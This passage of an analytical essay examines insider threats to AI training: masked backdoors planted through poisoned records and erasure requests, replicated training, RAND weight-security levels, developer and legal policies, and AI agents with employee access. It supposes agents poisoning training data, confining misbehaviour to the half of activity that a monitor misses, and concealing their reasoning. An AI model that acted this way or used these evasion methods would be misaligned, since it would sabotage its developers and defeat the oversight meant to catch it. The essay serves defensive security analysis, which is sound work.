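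Relying on several parties instead of one is a partial defence. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) addresses the case of a client who sends data and training instructions to a cloud provider that may be malicious. Such a provider can use any amount of poisoned data and change the training procedure to avoid detection, which makes several earlier defences unsuitable or unreliable. The proposed method gives the same job to several providers and compares the resulting models. Honestly trained models should differ only by chance, so a backdoored one stands out, provided that at least one provider is honest.

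A company could do the same with its own staff by having two employees train the model separately and comparing the results. If each employee had an independent 1 per cent chance of being malicious, both would be malicious in one pair out of 10,000. The method requires a second training run and assumes that the data sent to both employees is clean. If the engineer has already poisoned the data, two honest employees will train models with the same backdoor, and comparing the models won't reveal it.

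A threat model that assumes an insider has to name the insider's role, because no single role is the worst case for every defense. Comparing training runs can catch a malicious trainer but misses a malicious data engineer. Checking the data against a trusted source can catch the data engineer, but it misses the trainer if the trainer can add poison during the run.

### Whether insiders can do everything outsiders can

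The worst-case argument also assumes that an insider can do everything an outsider can. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven kinds of access that an attacker might have. The widest is "pipeline access", which covers the training data, the algorithm, the model and its outputs. Narrower kinds include access to the labels, access to data that resembles the training set, and permission to submit inputs and see only the model's decisions.

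Someone with pipeline access can do almost anything on the list, but few employees at a large company have it. A labeller can alter labels but may never see the model. The labeller can still use the public service like any customer, or buy an expired domain and put poisoned pictures on it. The assumption is therefore nearly always true with respect to access.

Outsiders have some advantages that insiders are less likely to share, such as being hard to identify or having a genuine right to erasure. An attack that depends on a valid erasure request can therefore be easier for a customer than for a member of staff.

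### Knowledge that only insiders have

Some attacks seem to need information that never leaves the company, such as the contents of private records or the owner's method of erasure.

Researchers sometimes assume such knowledge in the threat model and then find that the attack can work without it, as Huang and colleagues did with their harmful erasure requests. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, the attacker acts as an ordinary contributor who supplies records and later asks the owner to erase those same records. The owner checks each request against hashes of the training data to reject altered records. The attacker passes this check without inside help because the owner trained on those exact records.

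In other cases, the attack assumes knowledge that only an insider would plausibly have. Many published attacks on network intrusion detectors, for example, compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the model's output. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) objects that a real attacker has no access to a deployed model's gradients and that outsiders cannot normally query such a detector at all. The engineer who maintains the detector can do both. A paper could make its threat model plausible by naming her as the attacker, but it would then have to explain why she would use gradients when she can edit the detector's settings.

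### What real attackers do

The broadest objection to generous threat models comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), whose paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* argues that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training set, and in a small sample of the rest the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

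Published research rarely accounts for the money or effort an attack requires. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 concerned attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of these gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort. Papers on attacks usually count queries instead, which can be misleading. In a phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. The winners may have saved queries by taking more time.

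This evidence concerns outsiders trying to get past finished models. A phishing detector's logs could not reveal that an employee had poisoned its training data, and companies may keep such an incident out of public databases. Apruzzese and colleagues admit at the end of their slides that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

Their principle about cost still applies to insiders. The two Beijing cases fit it, since neither Tian's interference at ByteDance nor Wang's deletion required knowing how models learn.

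Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This is a good answer to the worst-case argument when money is short. It is less convincing for a company whose models could do great harm, because one capable insider might do more damage than thousands of unskilled outsiders.

An attacker also needs a reason to attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some would not have given a real attacker what they wanted, even if they had succeeded. Others were demonstrations by academics, and it was unclear who else would want to carry them out.

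The engineer's accusation about a faked deletion is open to the same criticism. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists personal grievance, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign state among insiders' motives. A grievance could explain the accusation, but a spy would have little use for it and would more likely want to copy the model or put a backdoor in it.

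### Simpler means

A person who can alter training usually has easier ways to reach the same goal than using duplicates and erasure requests. *AI Integrity* describes how an attacker could train a poisoned model separately and swap it for the real one, or introduce bugs into the training infrastructure to slow development. The table compares these and other simple methods with the attacks from the unlearning experiments.

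| Goal | Attack through erasure | Simpler method | Access the simpler method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discredit the owner over a deletion | Add copies of records, then have them erased | Publicise a real deletion that the company handled badly | Knowledge of the company's deletions |
| Make the model worse | Add a copy of a training environment, then have it erased | Delete files or introduce a bug | Permission to change files or code |
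| Plant a backdoor | Add poisoned and masking records, then have the masking records erased | Add only the poisoned records, or replace the finished model | Permission to add data, or to overwrite the stored model |
| Remove the evidence | Ask the owner to erase poisoned records | Delete them directly | The deletion tool |

The objection is strongest for backdoors, because adding only the poisoned records needs no extra access, and masking merely helps the model pass its tests before release. Swapping the model is even more direct, but a company can detect it by comparing the checksums of the approved model and the one in use. *AI Integrity* recommends both this check and signed records of each stage of development.

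For the other goals, an attacker may lack the permission that the simple method needs, because companies divide permissions among their staff (see the table's last column). The data engineer can add records but may be unable to delete any. She can get around this with an erasure request, which has a colleague with the deletion tool remove records for her. Similarly, someone who can add training environments but cannot edit existing ones may be able to make the agent worse in an existing environment by having a copy of it erased.

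The strength of this reply depends on how the company builds its models. Bitton and colleagues compare two ways of doing so, drawing on the systems that Uber and Google use. In a research pipeline, a data scientist extracts the data, prepares it, trains the model and evaluates it, usually by hand and on one machine. In a production pipeline, separate components do this automatically on a cluster of computers, and the company can give different people control of each component. An erasure request might be useful to an engineer in a production pipeline, but not to a data scientist working alone on one machine, who can already do everything in the table.

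Divided permissions also give attackers a reason to cooperate. Duddu and colleagues define collusion as explicit coordination in which one adversary's attack improves another's, and suggest that attackers might sell each other information or share costs. Their framework covers attackers who poison a model to help someone who later queries it, and attackers who query the same model for different purposes. It does not cover someone who adds records for another person who will later ask for those records to be deleted. The engineer and her friend are still a clear example of what CISA, according to Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, calls a collusive threat, in which an insider works with someone outside the organisation.

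### Whether the request is deniable

The other reply to the "simpler means" objection is that an erasure request looks innocent. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* describes its attackers as contributors "misusing their authorized rights". People don't have to justify asking for their own data to be erased, as they would if they deleted a directory.

This can make a complicated attack the rational choice. Suppose an attack is worth

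sB − c − dP

to the attacker. Here s is the chance of success, B the benefit, c the effort, d the chance that the company traces the attack, and P the penalty. Take a benefit of 10 and a penalty of 50. Deleting files might succeed 90 per cent of the time with no effort but lead to discovery half the time, which gives 9 − 0 − 25 = −16. An attack through copies and an erasure request might succeed only 30 per cent of the time and take an effort of 1, but lead to discovery just 2 per cent of the time. It is then worth 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The numbers are invented, but they show how an insider who fears punishment could prefer a method that is a third as likely to work.

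The result depends heavily on d, the chance of discovery. If the company raises d to 10 per cent by comparing erasure requests with its records of who loaded the data, the attack is worth 3 − 1 − 5 = −3 and the engineer is better off doing nothing.

The friend can also deny wrongdoing more easily than the engineer, by claiming to have made an honest mistake about whose photographs they were. The engineer might seem to have loaded the duplicates through carelessness until someone discovers that she knows the person who asked to have them removed. Wang's claim that he thought the deleted files were useless failed in a similar way once prosecutors learned of his promise to an acquaintance.

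Attackers who add their own data and later ask to withdraw it have the best cover, because they need no accomplice and the request is truthful. Clients in a federated system can do this, as can customers whose uploads a company uses for training. The reply about deniability is therefore most convincing when the attacker does not need to be an employee.

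## What developers' security rules say about insiders

An employee who wants to profit from inside access can copy a model, which takes less skill than poisoning its training and yields something to sell. The best-known security guidance for AI developers, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the American research organisation RAND, addresses this kind of theft. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

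| Level | Strongest attackers it should stop | New measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of staff can open the weights, and a log records who does |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Logs that accept new entries but no edits |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Background checks, two-person approval of sensitive code, limits on how many people have access |
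| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | A 24-hour wait before changes to code that handles the weights, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervised access to the data centre for everyone |

RAND's SL2 does not cover protection against insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer at SL2 may therefore have taken every measure the guidance recommends for stopping ordinary hackers but done very little to guard against its own engineers. In 2024, RAND thought that no developer could yet reach SL5.

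SL3 caps the number of people with each kind of access. At most 100 may run their own code on the weights with restricted output, at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. The thirty or so experts RAND interviewed, including two specialists in insider threats, disagreed sharply about such caps. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

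SL3 also includes training staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

### Limits on what leaves and what enters

Many of RAND's measures restrict how much data can leave. Under one arrangement for SL3, researchers may run any code on the weights, but each can take out only a gigabyte of results a month. One researcher copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would need about 83 years, and fifty working together would need 20 months. RAND advises developers to assume a thief could need only a tenth of the data or less, which cuts the 20 months to two.

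The gigabyte limit applies only to outgoing data, but a saboteur moves data in and needs very little of it. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which come to less than two megabytes of text.

RAND says its guidance covers theft, copying and imitation of the weights, but not "integrity", the security term for keeping a system free of unauthorised changes. Its list of 38 attack methods omits data poisoning because it is unlikely to help anyone steal a model. RAND concentrates on weights partly because developers often take training data from public sources and have less control over it. The weights are therefore easier to protect, but that is no reason to treat the data as less important.

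Some of the SL3 measures would protect training anyway. Two-person approval applies to any code that can access the weights, which includes training code because it adjusts them. A change to the loss calculation like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's should therefore need a second person's approval. The data engineer could still load a new batch of training pictures alone, because pictures aren't code. RAND also recommends comparing security software regularly with a read-only reference copy, and notes that developers could extend this check to the integrity of the whole system.

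Some later proposals deal with tampering directly. Nevo, who led the work on RAND's guidance, outlines a national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level into a standard for AI data centres. RAND's own extension, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), is again about secrecy. It sets out five parallel levels for the know-how behind models, and an employee could give away some of that know-how in a short conversation.

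### Which insiders the rules leave out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. In May 2025 the company introduced a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the security side of ASL-3 as preventing people from illicitly obtaining the weights. According to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy, the security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until that month, when version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

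The exclusion of sophisticated insiders remained in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, says that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The exclusion leaves out the people most able to attack training without anyone noticing. An insider needs no sophistication to stop a colleague's program, but probably does need it to write a loss function that plants a backdoor and tunes itself.

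Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. In the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the new version as requiring protection against insiders, recommending that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and naming RAND's SL4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, keeps its recommendations for industry separate from the company's own roadmap, so a recommendation that developers meet SL4 is not evidence that Anthropic meets it. Including the chief executive is still an advance, because two-person approval is weak against executives.

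*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which calls for safeguards "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external) and model misalignment risks". This covers every employee, however skilled, but it is a goal, and Anthropic's narrower standard may reflect a more honest estimate of what a company can do. The paper also quotes a passage from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework about a different kind of insider, an AI model that undermines human control while the company uses it internally.

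Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to protecting against insider threats from both people and models, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". "Sabotage" is broad enough to include poisoned training. The Code applies only to developers that have signed it, and others must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

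California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest to naming insiders as a threat. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties, and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text, and neither law sets a minimum standard. A developer must describe its practices and follow them, so a developer with weak practices would comply if it described them accurately.

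It is also unclear whether poisoning counts as modifying the weights. The engineer only adds records, and a training run that her employer has authorised then changes the weights. A court might still call the change unauthorised, since nobody approved the poisoned records. But a developer could equally read the clause as covering only people who edit the stored model, and write its security plan accordingly.

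### Evidence for regulators

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests how developers could make these general duties more specific. It sorts the evidence on insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Evidence on means shows how much more harm an employee could do with an internal model than with a public one, for example in developing weapons. Evidence on motive covers vetting, breaches of security rules and the number of staff the company has flagged as possible risks. For opportunity, a developer would report how many people have each kind of access, what it logs, which actions need several people's approval, and how its defences performed against testers playing an insider backed by a foreign intelligence service.

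The guide would keep all this in a confidential annex so that malicious insiders couldn't read it, just as companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests. That is a good reason to hide the details, but complete secrecy would weaken deterrence. At SL3, RAND wants employees to know that the company monitors their use of the weights. At SL4, it adds monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. A developer could similarly announce that it checks every deletion against a request, but tell only the regulator how it does so.

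Confidential evidence is of little use unless someone independent examines it. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the report's argument and its redactions. In another review, METR (2026) used non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Both reviews concerned risks from models, but the same arrangement would work for evidence about employees.

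The proposed evidence has a gap on training. The guide's examples of access are querying a model, fine-tuning it and reaching its weights. It also excludes harm that insiders cause without using an internal model, and it doesn't cover how many people can add training data, edit training code or run a deletion tool. A regulator could therefore receive the whole annex without learning that number, which was also missing from Grosse and colleagues' survey.

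A developer can have many contractors with routine access to training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. They generated about 133 million exchanges without the filters that should stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon. The article is about misuse, but workers on such platforms typically rate a model's answers so that the developer can train on the ratings, which gives them routine access to training. Each person averaged about 2,660 exchanges, roughly ten times the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. However, those documents went into pretraining, and nobody has shown that one worker's ratings could plant a backdoor.

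### What the safeguards would do against the earlier attacks

The code repository enforces two-person approval by blocking a change until a second account has approved it. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this, for instance by editing the file directly. The 24-hour wait at SL4 guards against an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers and could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight.

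Requiring approval for code changes would have obstructed the ByteDance intern if, as the company alleges, he altered code that his colleagues used. It would stop a malicious loss term only if the reviewer understood the mathematics. It would probably not stop the data engineer, even if the firm extended it to data, because her pictures are ordinary. A reviewer who opened every one would find nothing wrong unless they also compared the batch with what was already in the store.

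Divided privileges give each account only the permissions that its user's job requires. At SL3, RAND also recommends that permissions expire unless someone renews them. Expiry could have stopped Wang from deleting his employer's files on the old cluster. Dividing privileges also prevents the person who loads data from running the deletion tool, but in the duplication attack, the attacker avoids this restriction by using an erasure request.

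Signed records use hashes, the short codes that can also protect the pictures in public datasets. After a training run, the system could apply the hash function H and store

record = sign(H(data), H(code), H(model))

with a key that no employee can read. Before release, the developer recomputes the three codes and checks the signature. If someone has replaced the finished model, or changed the data after a colleague approved it, the codes will not match. Dated records of this kind would also give the engineer's employer evidence against her accusation.

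Hashing does not reveal whether data was poisoned before it was hashed. The record accurately shows which data the model came from, even if that data was poisoned. RAND similarly warns that SLSA, a standard for tracing how software was built, helps establish where a program came from but does not rule out malicious code in the source.

Training is reproducible if a second run with the same data, code and random seed gives the same model. A colleague who repeats the run with the approved code would then expose an insider who had secretly used different code or a harmful data order in the original run. Like the comparison of two employees' training runs, this check would miss a backdoor that comes from the stored data or the approved code.

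It is difficult to repeat a large model's run exactly because computers round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, so two honest runs can give different results. The person checking has to allow for some difference, and an attacker could try to hide changes within that allowance.

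Repeating a whole training run also doubles the computing required. Developers can use less by saving the model at intervals and repeating only some of the stretches in between. If an insider tampered with 10 of 1,000 stretches and a colleague repeats 50 chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the altered stretches is about 40 per cent, and the check uses 5 per cent of the original computing. That may deter an insider who would lose their career if caught, but the check would miss the tampering about 60 per cent of the time, which is too often to certify a model.

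Audit logs record who did what. To make them hard to alter, a developer can link the entries:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

The bars mean "joined to". Each code depends on all the entries before it, so altering entry 500 changes every code from there on. If another department holds a copy of the latest code, that copy will no longer match the one in the altered log. At SL4, RAND recommends protecting the logs with hardware, for example by sending entries over a one-way connection to a separate network.

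Logs don't prevent anything by themselves. Somebody who compared the logged erasures with the requests would catch an employee who erased masking records without a request. Against the engineer, the logs would help only after the accusation.

A masked backdoor planted by a customer gets past all five safeguards. Reviewers see ordinary uploads, nobody exceeds their permissions, the signatures are valid, a second training run produces the same model, and the logged deletion matches a genuine request. Safeguards against insiders separate authorised from unauthorised actions, and this attacker does nothing unauthorised until someone uses the trigger.

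### AI agents with an employee's access

Developers also give AI agents much of the access that makes employees dangerous. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes internal models that can reach training infrastructure, safety tests, weights and private code, and argues that models built to automate research will need extensive access of this kind. An agent that writes training examples or builds simulated environments does the data engineer's job, and could poison what it produces or corrupt the code that trains the next model. The guide warns that such damage could compound over time.

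An agent may also give an outsider an insider's access. If a developer gave routine access to its machines to an agent with a backdoor like Hu and colleagues', the stranger who posted the poisoned web pages it was trained on could act from inside without being an employee or stealing a password. Similarly, an employee who planted a secret loyalty in a model could leave the company while the model kept its permissions. No case of either is publicly known.

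Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, described in the blog rud.is (2026), gives some figures on how the company monitors its agents. Roughly half the text its agents process reaches a monitor at some point. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 sequences of agent actions a week to researchers, who read them. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

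An agent, or a person directing one, who knew which half of uses the monitor covered could confine misbehaviour to the other half indefinitely. If misbehaviour fell at random instead, five separate incidents would all escape only about 3 per cent of the time. The risk of deliberate evasion gave Anthropic good reason to leave the specific weaknesses out of the public version. According to rud.is, the company wanted to keep them out of search engines and training data, so it was hiding them from future models as well as from people.

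The Next Web reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. rud.is connects the change to cyber incidents. Neither rating is a probability, so the size of the change is hard to judge. For tampering with training, it would be more informative to know how much model-written code enters production without human review and whether models can increase their own access, both of which *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks developers to report.

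### Whether an agent is an adversary

A threat model needs an attacker with a goal, and people often dispute whether an agent that exceeds its permissions has one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* counts an action as misbehaviour only if the model intentionally pursues goals contrary to the developer's, which excludes bugs and failures of ability. After an incident, investigators may learn from the log only that the agent's account did something it should not have done. They had the same difficulty when an employee's password might have been stolen, but they could interview the employee and expect the answer to be about a real motive.

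An agent's intent hardly matters when a developer decides what it may do. A rule that no account can delete a dataset by itself works equally well whether the agent is malicious, confused or carrying a hidden backdoor. Researchers already treat agents as adversaries in control evaluations, where they give a model a harmful objective and measure how often it gets past the safeguards.

Intent matters a great deal after an incident. If an agent deleted a dataset because its instructions were ambiguous, clearer ones may solve the problem. They will probably not help if the agent was pursuing some aim of its own, which other copies of the same model may share. Calling every such agent an adversary would assume hostile intent before anyone had investigated.

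Safeguards designed for people also need changes before they are applied to models. A developer cannot threaten a model with prosecution, but it can give the model the same fake opportunity for sabotage thousands of times and count how often it attempts sabotage, which no employer could do with an engineer. A low count is less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested.

Two-person approval depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If two employees each independently miss 10 per cent of harmful changes, both will miss 1 per cent. Two copies of one model with the same 10 per cent miss rate may miss exactly the same changes, so the combined rate would stay at 10 per cent. If the model has a backdoor, both copies might approve a change because it contains the trigger. At least one reviewer should therefore be a person or a model with different training.

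*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* predicts that motive will become the most important part of the argument in the long run, because highly capable models in wide use may have the means and opportunity to do harm. This is plausible, but motive is also the hardest part to measure, in both models and staff, so its predicted importance would be a poor reason to relax access controls in the meantime.

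There appears to be no confirmed public case of an agent deliberately tampering with another model's training. The clearest human case is still ByteDance's, where interference disrupted training but had no known effect on a released model. Training has also gone wrong without an adversary. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes at least two separate incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to conceal its reasoning. The incidents affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the Mythos Preview incident had changed the final model's reasoning.

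Repeating those training runs exactly would have reproduced the mistake, and signed records would have certified it. An employee who wanted to make a model harder to monitor could have caused the same fault on purpose and called it an accident when colleagues found it.
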